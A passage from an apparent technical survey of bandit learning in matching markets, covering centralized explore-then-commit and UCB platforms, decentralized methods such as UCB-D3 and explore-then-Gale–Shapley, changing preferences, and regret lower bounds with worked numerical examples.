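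After exploration, an agent can lose reward only if somebody submitted an invalid ranking, by the lemma on valid rankings. The probability of this is at most NK exp(−hΔ²/4), where Δ is the smallest gap between any agent's optimal match and a worse arm. Let D be the most that the agent can lose in one round with an arm. Then

optimal regret ≤ hS + (T − hK) × D × NK exp(−hΔ²/4)

A larger h raises the first term and lowers the second. Since S is less than KD, the whole bound is at most

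KD × (h + TN exp(−hΔ²/4))

One more trial of each arm adds 1 to the first term in the brackets and removes a fraction of about Δ²/4 from the second. The two effects balance when the second term has fallen to 4/Δ². Solving for h gives (4/Δ²) log(TNΔ²/4). Liu and colleagues add 1 inside the logarithm so that the result can't be negative, and they require at least one trial:

h = max{1, (4/Δ²) log(1 + TNΔ²/4)}

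The regret is then of order K log T/Δ². With five agents, five arms and 100,000 rounds, the formula gives:

| Smallest gap Δ | Trials of each arm (h) | Rounds of exploration | Bound on the chance of an invalid ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 852 | about 4,300 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 9,197 | about 46,000 | 8% |

With the smaller gap, exploration takes nearly half of all rounds, yet the formula still leaves a higher risk of error because each further trial would add so much regret. For an agent with D = 0.8, the regret bound is about 3,100 with the larger gap and 32,900 with the smaller one.

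### Why the platform has to know the gap

The platform must choose h before it has any data, and the right h depends on T and Δ. Liu and colleagues think that a platform could feasibly know T in some cases, but could not plausibly know Δ. The gap Δ depends on every agent's preferences, so a single agent with two nearly equal arms can determine how long everyone has to explore.

Guessing the gap too low or too high increases regret. If the platform assumes a gap of 0.05 and the true gap is 0.2, it explores for about eleven times as long as it needs to. If it assumes 0.2 and the true gap is 0.05, it stops after 4,300 rounds. With normal rewards of variance 1, an agent still has a 15% chance of misranking two arms that differ by 0.05 at that point, and the platform never revises the matching. A longer horizon barely helps, because when the assumed gap is four times too large, the bound on the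 error probability falls only in proportion to T^(−1/16), so the regret bound grows almost as fast as T.

Setting h from T and K alone comes with a guarantee for a lone agent, but that guarantee fails in a market. A lone agent can also use the observed rewards to decide when to stop exploring, as in successive elimination, but Liu and colleagues rule this out for their platform because it has no access to the rewards.

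The rotation also does not use anything the agents already know. An employer who has already worked with every worker must still hire each of them h times.

### A new ranking in every round

The second platform leaves exploration to the agents. In each round:

1. Each agent computes its UCB score for every arm and ranks the arms by score.
2. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm on these rankings, with the agents proposing.
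3. Each agent gets its assigned arm, observes a reward, and updates that arm's average and count.

Neither the agents nor the platform needs to know T or Δ. An agent that already knows its preferences can submit its true ranking from the first round.

The regret proof counts the rounds in which the matching is unstable under the true preferences. In a round with a stable matching, every agent gets at least its pessimal match, so its pessimal regret does not increase. An unstable matching contains a blocking pair: some agent j holds arm b although it would do better with arm a, and arm a would accept it. Liu and colleagues call agent j and the two arms a blocking triplet. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

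1. The platform's matching is always stable under the submitted rankings. Arm a really does prefer agent j to its current partner, or has no partner. The pair can therefore fail to block under the submitted rankings only if agent j ranked arm b above arm a.
2. Agent j ranks by UCB, so the worse arm b had the higher score.
3. Agent j receives arm b in that round and observes its reward. The margin for arm b shrinks, just as it does when a lone agent picks an overrated arm.
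4. By the calculation for a lone agent, this can happen at most about 5 + 6 log T/Δ² times on average, where Δ here is the gap between arms a and b for agent j.

Adding these limits over all possible triplets bounds the number of unstable rounds. An agent has about K²/2 pairs of arms, but most of them have large gaps. If neighbouring arms in its true ranking differ by at least Δ, the next arm down is at least Δ worse, the one after that at least 2Δ worse, and so on. The sum of 1/(1Δ)², 1/(2Δ)², 1/(3Δ)² and so on is less than 2/Δ², however many arms there are. Each better arm therefore contributes at most about 12 log T/Δ² rounds. With K such arms for each of N agents,

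pessimal regret ≤ D × (6NK² + 12NK log T/Δ²)

which is of order NK log T/Δ². D is now measured from the agent's pessimal match, and Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms for any agent.

The argument does not bound optimal regret, which can still grow in proportion to T, as it did in the three-agent market of the previous section.

### Markets in which the bound is much smaller

The general bound sums over every triplet, but one agent's loss may depend on only a few of them. To bound how often agent i gets an arm worse than its pessimal match, it is enough to find a set of triplets such that every unstable matching that gives the agent that arm contains at least one of them. Liu and colleagues call this set a cover. Their theorem uses the cover that gives the smallest sum, and they work out two cases.

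In the first, all agents rank the arms 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all arms rank the agents 1, 2, 3 and so on. Agent i's stable match is arm i. Suppose it gets a worse arm instead. The i − 1 agents above it can hold at most i − 1 of the arms 1 to i, so at least one of these arms is free or belongs to a lower-ranked agent. That arm would accept agent i, which must have underrated it. The cover therefore consists only of agent i's own mistakes about i better arms, and its regret is at most

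sum over arms worse than arm i of (5i × gap + 6i log T/gap)

where each gap is measured from arm i. The bound contains only agent i's own gaps and divides by the gap instead of its square. For example, suppose five agents all have means of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for five arms, and rewards are 0 or 1. Over 100,000 rounds, the two bounds on pessimal regret are:

| | General bound | Bound for common preferences |
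|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 69,700 | 730 |
| Agent 2 | 52,300 | 1,280 |
| Agent 3 | 34,800 | 1,560 |
| Agent 4 | 17,400 | 1,390 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 0 |

The factor i makes the bound increase at first as we move to lower-ranked agents, but these agents also have fewer arms below their match. Agent 5's stable match is the worst arm, so it can't do worse than that match.

In the second case, agent i and arm i are each other's first choice, for every i. Whenever agent i is matched with another arm, agent i and arm i would both prefer to be matched with each other, so a single triplet covers all unstable matchings that give agent i a particular wrong arm. Each agent's regret bound is therefore the same as for a lone agent running UCB. If each agent had the five means above, with 0.9 for its own arm, each agent's bound would be 730.

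In both cases, every unstable matching that hurts an agent can be traced to an error by that agent. This is not true in the two-agent market of the previous section, where agent 1's errors hurt agent 2.

### Comparing the two platforms

| | ETC platform | UCB platform |
|---|---|---|
| Must know in advance | T and Δ | neither |
| Rankings from each agent | one | one per round |
| Optimal regret | order K log T/Δ² | can grow in proportion to T |
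| Pessimal regret | at most the optimal regret | order NK log T/Δ² |
| Unstable matchings | usually throughout exploration, then in every later round or none | at most order NK log T/Δ² rounds, spread over the whole run |

The ETC platform has the better guarantee if the gap is known. Its bound lacks the factor N because all agents explore during the same rounds, whereas the proof for the UCB platform counts mistakes as if no two agents made them in the same round. This makes the UCB bound loose in small markets. With five agents, five arms, gaps of 0.2 and 100,000 rounds, it allows about 87,000 unstable rounds, and with gaps of 0.05 it exceeds the number of rounds.

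The UCB platform is more useful than the ETC platform when participants can leave an unstable matching. It assigns arms using the agents' current estimates from the start, while the ETC platform assigns them without regard to preferences until exploration ends. The UCB platform's mistakes also become rarer over time, but never stop completely because the margins of untried arms keep growing with log t.

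*A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* describes central platforms as rarely realistic because one body must choose actions for many participants. Uba and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits*, reply that ride-hailing and food delivery apps assign tasks centrally.

### Ending exploration without knowing the gap

Later platforms collect more information, so they neither need to know Δ nor have to accept pessimal regret. In Uba and Yamaguchi's design, the platform sees the rewards and keeps a confidence interval for every agent-arm pair. In each round, it checks whether it can use the intervals to rank all available arms for every agent. If it can, it runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Otherwise, it matches agents and arms at random to collect more data.

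As long as the intervals contain the true means, the Gale–Shapley rounds use correct rankings, so only exploration causes optimal regret. The intervals separate after about 16 log T/Δ² observations of each pair. A random matching includes a particular agent–arm pair with probability at least 1/K, so each observation takes at most K rounds on average. Adding up the waiting times for all NK pairs gives optimal regret of order NK² log T/Δ², and no one needs to know Δ.

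This sum treats the pairs as if the platform observed them one at a time. If all agents and arms are always available, a fixed rotation collects the same data in about 16K log T/Δ² rounds, which is smaller by a factor of NK. Uba and Yamaguchi adapt their stopping rule from Kong and Li, who had already achieved regret of order K log T/Δ² without a platform.

A platform can stop the rotation at the right time without seeing the rewards. In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025), participants send partial rankings, which order two options only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. If some matching is stable however the missing comparisons turn out, the platform uses it. Otherwise, it continues the rotation for another round. Liu and colleagues' objection therefore applies to platforms that collect only complete rankings, since these don't show which comparisons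 are still uncertain.

### Choosing who pays for exploration

A platform also controls which matchings it uses to explore, and this determines who bears the cost. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*, study this choice when all arms rank the agents 1, 2, 3 and the platform sees the rewards. One of their markets has these means:

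| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each agent's stable match is the arm with the same number. To confirm this, the platform must have agent 1 try arm 2, and agent 2 try arm 3, about 200 log T times each in the long run. Agent 1 must also try arm 3 about 2 log T times. Agent 3 has nothing to learn, because it gets whichever arm is left.

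The platform can run the two long comparisons at the same time. Agent 3 then has to take arm 1, its worst. Alternatively, the platform can run them one after the other. While agent 1 tries arm 2, agent 3 keeps arm 3 and agent 2 gets arm 1, which is worth nothing to it. While agent 2 tries arm 3, agent 3 moves to arm 2 and loses only 0.01 per round. Including the short comparison, each agent's regret divided by log T approaches:

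| Schedule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 22 | 20 | 202 |
| One after the other | 22 | 222 | 2.02 |

Total regret is almost the same, but a different agent incurs most of it. Xu and colleagues prove that a platform can approach the lowest possible weighted total regret for any fixed positive weights on the agents. The platform estimates the means, calculates the schedule that minimises regret under those weights, and follows it. The bounds for Liu and colleagues' platforms limit each agent's regret but provide no way to choose how it is divided among the agents. Xu and colleagues' regret results apply only where every agent has a different favourite arm, so the agents would not compete if they knew their preferences.

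### When preferences change

All of these guarantees assume that mean rewards stay the same. If illness makes a freelancer's work worse, for example, an employer that averages over all past jobs will be slow to notice. *Competing Bandits in Time Varying Matching Markets* (Muthirayan, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2022) adapts the UCB platform to changing rewards by having all agents discard their records and restart UCB at the same time, every H rounds.

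Let L be the number of changes over the whole run, counting one whenever the mean reward of one agent–arm pair changes. The bound has two parts:

- Until the first change after a restart, the blocking-triplet argument applies as before. Learning costs each agent an amount of order log H/Δ² after every restart, and there are about T/H restarts.
- After a change, old rewards can mislead the agents until the next restart. The proof treats all of these rounds as lost, which adds at most about H per change.

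Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the market, pessimal regret is at most of order

LH + (T/H) × log H/Δ²

Frequent restarts waste rounds on relearning, while rare restarts leave agents using outdated estimates for longer. Muthirayan and colleagues choose H = √(T/L), which gives regret of order √(LT) × (1 + 1/Δ²), up to logarithmic factors. The regret is sublinear in T if the number of changes grows more slowly than T.

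The chosen H does not depend on the gap Δ. With a million rounds (T) and 100 changes (L), H is 100 rounds, so in a market with five arms an agent can try each arm only about 20 times between restarts. That is far too few to detect a gap of 0.2 reliably. Including Δ when balancing the two terms of the bound gives H = √(T/L)/Δ, or 500 rounds in this example, and lowers the bound to order √(LT)/Δ. But the platform would then need to know Δ again.

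Muthirayan and colleagues warn that the constant in their bound can be exponentially large in the size of the market. Liu and colleagues' count rules this out, because there are fewer than NK² triplets. Muthirayan and colleagues also say that sublinear optimal regret is impossible without assumptions about preferences, even when preferences never change. Liu and colleagues show this impossibility only for the UCB platform, and their ETC platform achieves sublinear optimal regret.

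The platform may not know L either. Muthirayan and colleagues suggest that the platform treat the possible restart periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √T, as the arms of a second bandit problem. It tries a period for about √T rounds, records the total reward of all agents, and gradually favours the periods that do best. This adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret bound, which now covers only the agents' combined regret. A period that is good for the total may be bad for one agent, and the paper leaves bounding each agent's regret as an open problem.

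*Decentralized Competing Bandits in Non-Stationary Matching Markets* (Ghosh, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that means drift slowly, each changing by at most δ per round, in a serial dictatorship without a platform. An agent explores until one arm is clearly best, then keeps it for a time that depends on how large a gap it could detect and how fast the means may drift. Large gaps allow long periods without exploration. But whenever a higher-ranked agent starts exploring again, the agents below it have to explore too, even if their own preferences have not changed.

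Restarts discard data because the platform doesn't know what caused a change. In *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets*, Lin, Mauras and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss when the platform can see the cause. In their model, the platform sees each arm's features, such as a job's pay, deadline and required skills, before every round. An agent's mean reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the agent's weights never change. A worker may prefer different jobs on different days, but every completed job still helps to estimate the same weights.

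The platform starts with a guess of the gap and lowers it if too many rounds leave arms that it can't tell apart. When features are drawn at random, optimal regret grows only as a power of log T, and the platform doesn't need to know the gap or the number of changes. Under a mild condition on the features, regret also stays near T^(2/3) however small the gaps can be, which is impossible with fixed means. A fixed near-tie can cause losses in every round, but with random features near-ties occur only in some rounds. If gaps below ε occur in a share ε of rounds, learning to that precision takes about 1/ε² rounds and the remaining errors add about εT to regret. These two terms are equal at ε = T^(−1/3), where each is T^(2/3). The results require the platform to see the features that matter, so they would not help with an unreported illness.

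Finally, participants may come and go. Uba and Yamaguchi run the UCB platform each round with whoever is available. Mean rewards stay fixed, so returning agents can keep their old records. If all agents are present for a similar number of rounds and there are not too many arms, pessimal regret is again of order NK log T/Δ². Without such conditions, it can grow almost in proportion to T. In the example that shows this, one agent shares two arms with a series of newcomers, whom both arms prefer. Each newcomer has to learn its preferences, and while it explores, it repeatedly takes the arm that the permanent agent should have.

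## Learning without a platform

Without a platform, two agents can choose the same arm. Liu, Mania and Jordan proposed a version of ETC for this setting, but Sankararaman and colleagues point out that it requires every agent to know T and the gap. Later methods don't require agents to know the gap, but the agents may have to watch each other's matches or follow a common schedule.

### Staying away from arms that others hold

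Liu, Ruan and colleagues adapt UCB so that agents avoid conflicts they would lose. Their method, conflict-avoiding UCB, relies on visible matches and known priority orders. In each round after the first, every agent does the following:

1. With probability λ, it repeats its last choice.
2. Otherwise, it crosses off every arm that went in the last round to an agent which that arm prefers. Among the remaining arms, it chooses the one with the highest UCB score.
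3. If it gets the arm, it updates the arm's score. A lost conflict changes no score.

An arm stays crossed off for only one round, so an agent can return as soon as a rival leaves.

In a serial dictatorship, this works even with λ = 0. The highest-ranked agent soon spends nearly every round on its best arm, and the next agent avoids that arm by looking at the last round. Liu, Ruan and colleagues prove that the agent in position k loses a conflict, or gets an arm worse than its match, only if it or a higher-ranked agent has misjudged the order of two arms within about the last k rounds. UCB limits these mistakes, so regret is of order log T.

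If the arms have different priority orders, agents that never repeat a choice at random can get stuck. Suppose two agents both prefer arm 1 to arm 2, while arm 1 prefers agent 1 and arm 2 prefers agent 2. The only stable matching gives each agent the arm with its own number. If both happen to start on arm 1, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Both agents choose | Who gets it | Arm crossed off for the next round |
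|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arm 1 | agent 1 | arm 1, by agent 2 |
| 2 | arm 2 | agent 2 | arm 2, by agent 1 |
| 3 | arm 1 | agent 1 | arm 1, by agent 2 |
| 4 | arm 2 | agent 2 | arm 2, by agent 1 |

After round 1, agent 2 has only arm 2 left. Agent 1 could stay on arm 1, but it has never held arm 2, so arm 2 has an infinite score. Agent 1 therefore also picks arm 2 and loses to agent 2. Nobody held arm 1 in round 2 and agent 2 has never held it, so in round 3 agent 2 picks arm 1 and loses to agent 1. Neither agent ever gets the other's arm, so the infinite scores remain and the cycle never ends. Each agent gets its stable match in half of the rounds and nothing in the other half.

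More knowledge would break this cycle, but not every cycle. Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe a market where three agents know their preferences exactly and still follow one another from arm to arm. Every round has a conflict, and each agent gets nothing in one round out of every three.

Random repetition breaks such cycles. In the two-agent market, suppose agent 1 repeats arm 1 after round 1 while agent 2 moves to arm 2. Each now holds its stable match and rules out the other's arm, so both stay. This happens with probability λ(1 − λ) in each round of the cycle, or 9% for λ = 0.1.

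### A guarantee with an enormous constant

For markets with any preferences, Liu, Ruan and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds without a stable matching is at most

24 × N⁵K² / ε^(N⁴+1) × log T × (log T/Δ² + 3)

where ε = (1 − λ)λ^(N−1) and Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms for any agent. Pessimal regret is at most this number times the most that an agent can lose in one round. The argument goes as follows:

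1. If the matching is stable and every agent's scores put the best of its open arms first, every agent chooses the same arm again. Only a ranking error can therefore end a stable matching.
2. UCB limits the number of such errors to order log T/Δ², as it does for a lone agent.
3. After an error, the matching may have blocking pairs. With probability at least ε, one particular agent moves to its best open arm while the other N − 1 all repeat their choices. This removes one blocking pair.
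4. By a theorem of Abeledo and Rothblum, at most N⁴ moves of this kind, in the right order, lead from any matching to a stable one. The agents make the whole sequence by chance with probability at least ε^(N⁴).
5. To be almost certain of success, the proof has to allow for a number of attempts proportional to log T.

Each of about log T errors can thus cost about log T unstable rounds, which gives log² T.

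The constant in this bound is so large that the bound is useless as a forecast. With three agents, the constant contains the factor 1/ε⁸². This factor is smallest when λ = 2/3, which makes ε equal to 4/27 and the factor about 10⁶⁸. Even then, with three arms and a gap of 1, the bound is smaller than the number of rounds only after about 10⁷⁷ rounds. With λ = 0.1, the value the researchers used in their simulations, the factor is about 10¹⁶⁸.

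The simulations gave far better results. The researchers generated ten markets with random preferences at each of four sizes (5, 10, 15 and 20 agents, with an equal number of arms) and ran each market for up to 5,000 rounds. The mean rewards of neighbouring arms in an agent's ranking differed by 1, and rewards were normally distributed with variance 1. Larger markets took longer to settle, but the time grew much more slowly than exponentially. In a further test with ten agents, the similarity of their preferences made no visible difference, although similar preferences might be expected to cause more conflicts.

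The bound is very loose, partly because the proof counts only repairs to a matching in which a single agent moves and the others stay put. With 20 agents and λ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of such a round is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the simulated markets must have settled through rounds in which several agents moved at once.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues call the exponential dependence an artefact of their analysis. Their simulations support this claim for random preferences and large gaps, but can't rule out markets where learning is much slower. The researchers also cite proofs that similar random repair processes can take exponentially long in the worst case, even if every agent knows its preferences from the start.

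### Conflicts as signals

In UCB-D3, Sankararaman and colleagues' method for serial dictatorships, agents signal each other through planned conflicts, so they don't need to see each other's matches. A wrong signal can set off a cascade of errors.

The agents first find out their ranks. In round 1, all agents choose arm 1, and the one that gets it has rank 1 and keeps choosing that arm. The others choose arm 2 in round 2, and so on. After N − 1 rounds, every agent knows its rank.

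Learning phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds then alternate with announcements, in which each agent claims the arm it has just got most often. An announcement takes (N − 1) × K rounds. Each agent except the highest-ranked has K of these rounds to try every arm once, while all the others stay on the arms they have claimed. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 claim arms 2, 3 and 1:

| Rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
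|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | stays on arm 2 | tries arms 1, 2 and 3; loses arm 2 | stays on arm 1 |
| 4–6 | stays on arm 2 | stays on arm 3 | tries arms 1, 2 and 3; loses arms 2 and 3 |

In round 1, agent 2 takes arm 1 from agent 3. It therefore learns nothing about agent 3's claim, but it doesn't need to, because a lower-ranked agent can't block it. It learns from its only loss to avoid arm 2 in the next phase. Agent 3 learns to avoid arms 2 and 3.

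With five agents and five arms, each announcement takes 20 rounds. A million rounds contain about 20 phases, so the announcements take up only about 400 of the million rounds.

Most of a lower-ranked agent's regret comes from conflicts with higher-ranked agents that are still exploring. For rewards between 0 and 1, the part of the regret bound that grows with T is, for the agent in position j, at most

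18 log T × ((j − 1)(K + 1 − j)/Δ² + (K − j)/Δ)

where Δ is the smallest gap that matters to any agent. The first term covers lost conflicts and the second covers the agent's own exploration. With five arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, this comes to about 5,000 for agent 1, 39,800 for agent 3 and 24,900 for agent 5. Agent 3 has a higher limit than agent 5 because more arms are open to it, and a higher-ranked agent may be exploring any of them.

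Sankararaman and colleagues also compared methods in a market of five agents and five arms. Each agent had a different favourite arm with a mean reward of 0.9, and the other mean rewards were random numbers below 0.8. UCB-D3 had much lower regret than Liu, Mania and Jordan's decentralized ETC and about the same regret as their UCB method, which uses a platform. This market is fairly easy because agents that knew their preferences would never compete for an arm.

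The signals work only because all arms share one priority order. If different arms preferred different agents, losing an arm would not show that its holder has priority elsewhere, and no agent could start the process by settling on an arm undisturbed. Sankararaman and colleagues suggest an extension in which an agent also drops an arm for the rest of a phase after losing it often enough. Basu and colleagues later proved logarithmic regret for a related method under the α-condition.

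### Exploring in rotation, then proposing

UCB-D3 relies on a special market, and conflict-avoiding UCB guarantees only pessimal regret. Kong and Li's explore-then-Gale–Shapley method avoids both limitations. It reproduces the ETC approach without a platform, and agents need to know T but not the gap.

**Numbering.** For N rounds, every agent without a number chooses arm 1. The agent that gets arm 1 in round t takes number t and moves to arm 2 for the rest of this stage. The numbers follow arm 1's priority order, but they serve only to keep the agents apart, so the other arms can have any priority orders.

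To explore, the agents rotate through the arms, each starting from a place given by its number, so they never collide. They do this in blocks of 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on. After each block, every agent checks whether its confidence intervals separate its N best arms from each other and from all the rest. It does not have to rank the remaining arms, because their order can't affect the result.

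One signalling round follows. Each agent that has finished its ranking chooses the arm with its own number, and the others choose nothing. All agents see which arms were taken. If N arms were taken, they know that every ranking is finished, and they stop exploring together.

Each agent proposes by choosing the first arm on its list, and moves to the next whenever it loses a conflict. An arm does not need to store which agent it has accepted, because that agent chooses it again in every round. If the agents' rankings are correct, the process therefore reaches the agent-optimal matching within N² rounds.

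The intervals are as wide as in Kong, Tang and colleagues' method for markets with ties, so 96 log T/Δ² trials of each arm are again enough to separate them. The check may come just too late, and the next block of exploration is about as long as all previous blocks together, so the bound on exploration is twice as large:

optimal regret ≤ M × (192K log T/Δ² + smaller terms)

Here M is the mean reward of the agent's optimal match, and Δ is the smallest gap among any agent's N + 1 best arms.

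With five agents, five arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the bound allows for about 332,000 rounds of exploration. That figure assumes the averages are as misleading as the intervals permit. If neighbouring arms differ by 0.2 and rewards are normal with variance 1, exploration would usually end after 15 blocks, or about 65,500 rounds, and signalling would take 15 rounds.

Kong and Li's bound on optimal regret was the first for general decentralized markets to grow only polynomially with 1/Δ. The bound for an earlier ETC method by Basu and colleagues includes the term 2^((1/Δ²)^(1/ε)), where ε is chosen in advance. With ε = 1 and a gap of Δ = 0.1, this term is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Kong and Li's bound contains 1/Δ² instead, which is 100.

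Every employer has to wait for the slowest one. If one employer can't decide between two similar workers, all employers keep rotating, even those that finished long ago. Once employers start proposing, they never explore again, so the method can't respond if a worker's quality changes. Ghosh and colleagues' method for slowly drifting preferences does return to exploration, but it covers only serial dictatorships. According to Kong and Li, it also requires employers to see who got each worker.

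### Learning without agreed rules

Maheshwari and colleagues do without a common schedule or any knowledge of the arms' priority orders. Their method, which keeps an arm's value separate from the chance of getting it, has each agent do the following in every round:

1. It ranks the arms by UCB, using only rewards from successful picks.
2. It considers the top arm and decides at random whether to choose it or pass over it. Each arm has its own probability of being chosen when considered, which starts at 1/2.
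3. If it passes over the arm, it considers the next one. If it passes over all of them, it chooses the top arm.
4. It updates the probability for each arm it considered. Getting an arm counts as a gain of 1, losing a conflict as a loss of 1, and passing over an arm as 0.

An employer that keeps losing a good worker to a rival therefore makes that worker fewer offers, but does not conclude that the worker is bad. It still makes an occasional offer, which lets it notice if the rival leaves.

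The updates in the last step come from adversarial bandits, a branch of bandit theory that lets rewards change in any way over time. Ordinary UCB assumes that an arm's average reward is fixed, but an arm's availability changes while the other agents learn. Maheshwari and colleagues chose an adversarial algorithm whose regret is smaller when outcomes change less often, which suits a market where rivals' choices gradually settle.

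They prove logarithmic regret for α-reducible markets, where the stable pairs can settle one after another. The regret bound is of order

C × NK × log T × (1 + 1/Δ²)

where C grows with an agent's place in this sequence and can be exponential in N.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to their proof and point to simulations in which regret levelled off quickly. This happened even in markets that were not α-reducible, where they measured optimal regret. However, every simulated market had five agents and five arms, too few to show how C grows. The researchers tried two sets of preferences for each type of market, and neighbouring arms differed by 1.25, more than the standard deviation of a single reward.

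Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings*, use the same feedback but treat the market as a game. Each agent has a probability of choosing each arm. What an arm is worth to an agent is

mean reward × probability that no agent with priority chooses the arm

The women in Das and Kamenica's dating simulations used the same kind of product when they decided whom to ask. Because agents may choose at random, this game can have other equilibria besides the stable matchings. In the two-agent market from the background, suppose each agent's first choice has a mean of 0.9 and its second a mean of 0.6. If each picks its first choice with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing:

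- Agent 1's second choice prefers it to agent 2, so picking that arm always earns 0.6 on average.
- Its first choice prefers agent 2, which stays away with probability 2/3, so picking that arm earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

Etesami and Srikant prove that agents can turn such an equilibrium into a stable matching without talking to each other, provided that every arm was getting some proposals. Each agent keeps the arm it likes least among those it has been choosing. Here both agents end up with their second choice, which is the pessimal matching.

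The agents use exponential weights to learn an equilibrium. This standard method shifts probability towards options that have given higher rewards so far. Etesami and Srikant prove that regret is logarithmic in markets that satisfy the α-condition with the same order in both lines. These include all α-reducible markets and some others. Maheshwari and colleagues' algorithm has no coordinated phases, although Etesami and Srikant say that their method removes such phases from it. Their clearer advance is to state the constants in their bound explicitly and allow more markets.

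In markets with arbitrary preferences, exponential weights is known to reach a stable matching only if the agents start close enough to one. Etesami and Srikant therefore add another algorithm, which reaches a stable matching from any starting point with a probability as close to 1 as desired. *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) gives a rule that leads to the agent-optimal matching in any market without communication, again in a probabilistic sense. A follow-up, *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024), shows that simple trial and error is enough to reach some stable matching.

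A guarantee that agents eventually reach a stable matching is much weaker than a guarantee of low regret, since the agents may lose a great deal of reward on the way. Etesami and Srikant cite a proof by Ackermann and colleagues that agents who keep moving at random to better available arms can need exponentially many steps to reach a stable matching, even if they know their preferences. Explore-then-Gale–Shapley avoids such long searches because its agents all start proposing from the top of their lists at the same time, but they need a signal to coordinate that start.

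### Is a planned conflict still decentralized?

The methods require the following:

| Method | What an agent must see | What agents must know or agree on | Markets with a regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-avoiding UCB | who got each arm | priority orders, which agents can also learn from conflicts | all, for pessimal regret |
| UCB-D3 | its own conflicts | N, a numbering of the arms and a full schedule | serial dictatorships |
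| Explore-then-Gale–Shapley | its own conflicts, and which arms were taken in signalling rounds | N, T, a numbering of the arms and a full schedule | all, for optimal regret |
| Separate value and availability | its own conflicts | nothing beyond using the method | α-reducible |
| Exponential weights | its own conflicts | nothing beyond using the method | those with one common order of pairs |

Sankararaman and colleagues call a method decentralized if each agent's choices depend only on what that agent has observed. They explicitly allow agents to agree on a protocol before the first round. UCB-D3 meets this definition. It also requires agents to reveal less than a platform would, because each agent announces only one arm per phase instead of a full ranking.

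Maheshwari and colleagues object that such agents are still following a coordinated plan. In UCB-D3, agents communicate through planned conflicts, and somebody has to design the code and get everyone to use it. That is plausible for computing jobs that share servers and run the same software. It is much less plausible for employers on a labour platform, who would have to make offers to workers they don't want just to find out which ones were taken. A company that could enforce this schedule could probably collect the rankings itself.

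Agents can also communicate through planned conflicts, but only in a limited way. When two agents choose the same arm, only the loser notices, so in a serial dictatorship agents can send messages only to those ranked below them. This is enough for UCB-D3, because no agent has to know what those below it want. In Explore-then-Gale–Shapley, agents have to establish that all of them are ready, so the algorithm relies on matches that everyone can see. Kong and Li justify this requirement by noting that workers on Upwork list their recent jobs in their profiles, and they name removing it as a goal for future work.

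*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, from 2025, adapts its platform method for partial rankings to a decentralized market, which adds only a constant to regret. The public vacancies in Mirfakhar and colleagues' 2026 paper also work as signals, without a code agreed in advance.

Schedules also need a common clock. If one agent in Kong and Li's rotation counts one round ahead, then in every round it chooses the same arm as the agent with the next number, and one of the two always loses. Liu, Ruan and colleagues regard conflict-avoiding UCB's lack of phases as an advantage because an agent that arrives late or returns after a break can look at the last round and continue.

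## How small regret can be

Agents that learn their preferences have to spend some rounds on the wrong arms, so regret can't be made arbitrarily small. Sankararaman and colleagues prove that in some serial dictatorships, at least one agent's regret must be of order

max(N log T/Δ², K log T/Δ)

or more. Explore-then-Gale–Shapley guarantees order K log T/Δ², which is far higher when there are many more arms than agents, as when five employers choose among 100 workers.

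The lower bound applies to any method whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T for all possible mean rewards. Without this condition, a method could always give each agent the arm with the same number and have no regret in a market where that matching happened to be right.

### Why one agent's near-tie is expensive for another

In the market behind the N log T/Δ² term, all arms rank the agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rewards are 0 or 1. The means are:

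| | Arm with the agent's own number | Every other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to N − 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 − Δ |
| Agent N | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each agent's stable match is its favourite arm, so the agents would never compete if they knew their preferences. The proof shows how often agent 1 has to try arm N:

1. Imagine a second market that differs in one number: arm N's mean for agent 1 is slightly above 1/2. Agent 1's stable match is now arm N, so a good method must give it that arm in nearly every round.
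2. The same method must therefore behave very differently in the two markets. Only the rewards that agent 1 gets from arm N can tell them apart. A lost conflict looks the same in both markets, and so do all other rewards.
3. Each of these rewards provides little evidence, about 2Δ² on a logarithmic scale. To keep the chance of confusing the markets near 1/T, agent 1 needs about log T/(2Δ²) of them.
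4. Whenever agent 1 has arm N, agent 2 or any other agent does not. Agent N gets at best an arm worth 1/4, so it loses at least 1/4.

The same argument applies to agents 2 to N − 1. Arm N serves one agent per round, so their trials fall in different rounds and agent N's losses add up to at least about

(N − 1) × log T/(8Δ²)

in the long run. Sankararaman and colleagues give a weaker constant, 16 instead of 8. Their derivation also prints Δ²/4 where the result needs 4Δ².

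With a million rounds and Δ = 0.05, log T/Δ² is about 5,500 and log T/Δ is about 280. Including the constants, each higher-ranked agent tries arm N about 2,760 times, which adds about 140 to its own regret and about 690 to agent N's. If there are five agents, agent 5 has a total regret of about 2,760, although it has no difficult comparison of its own.

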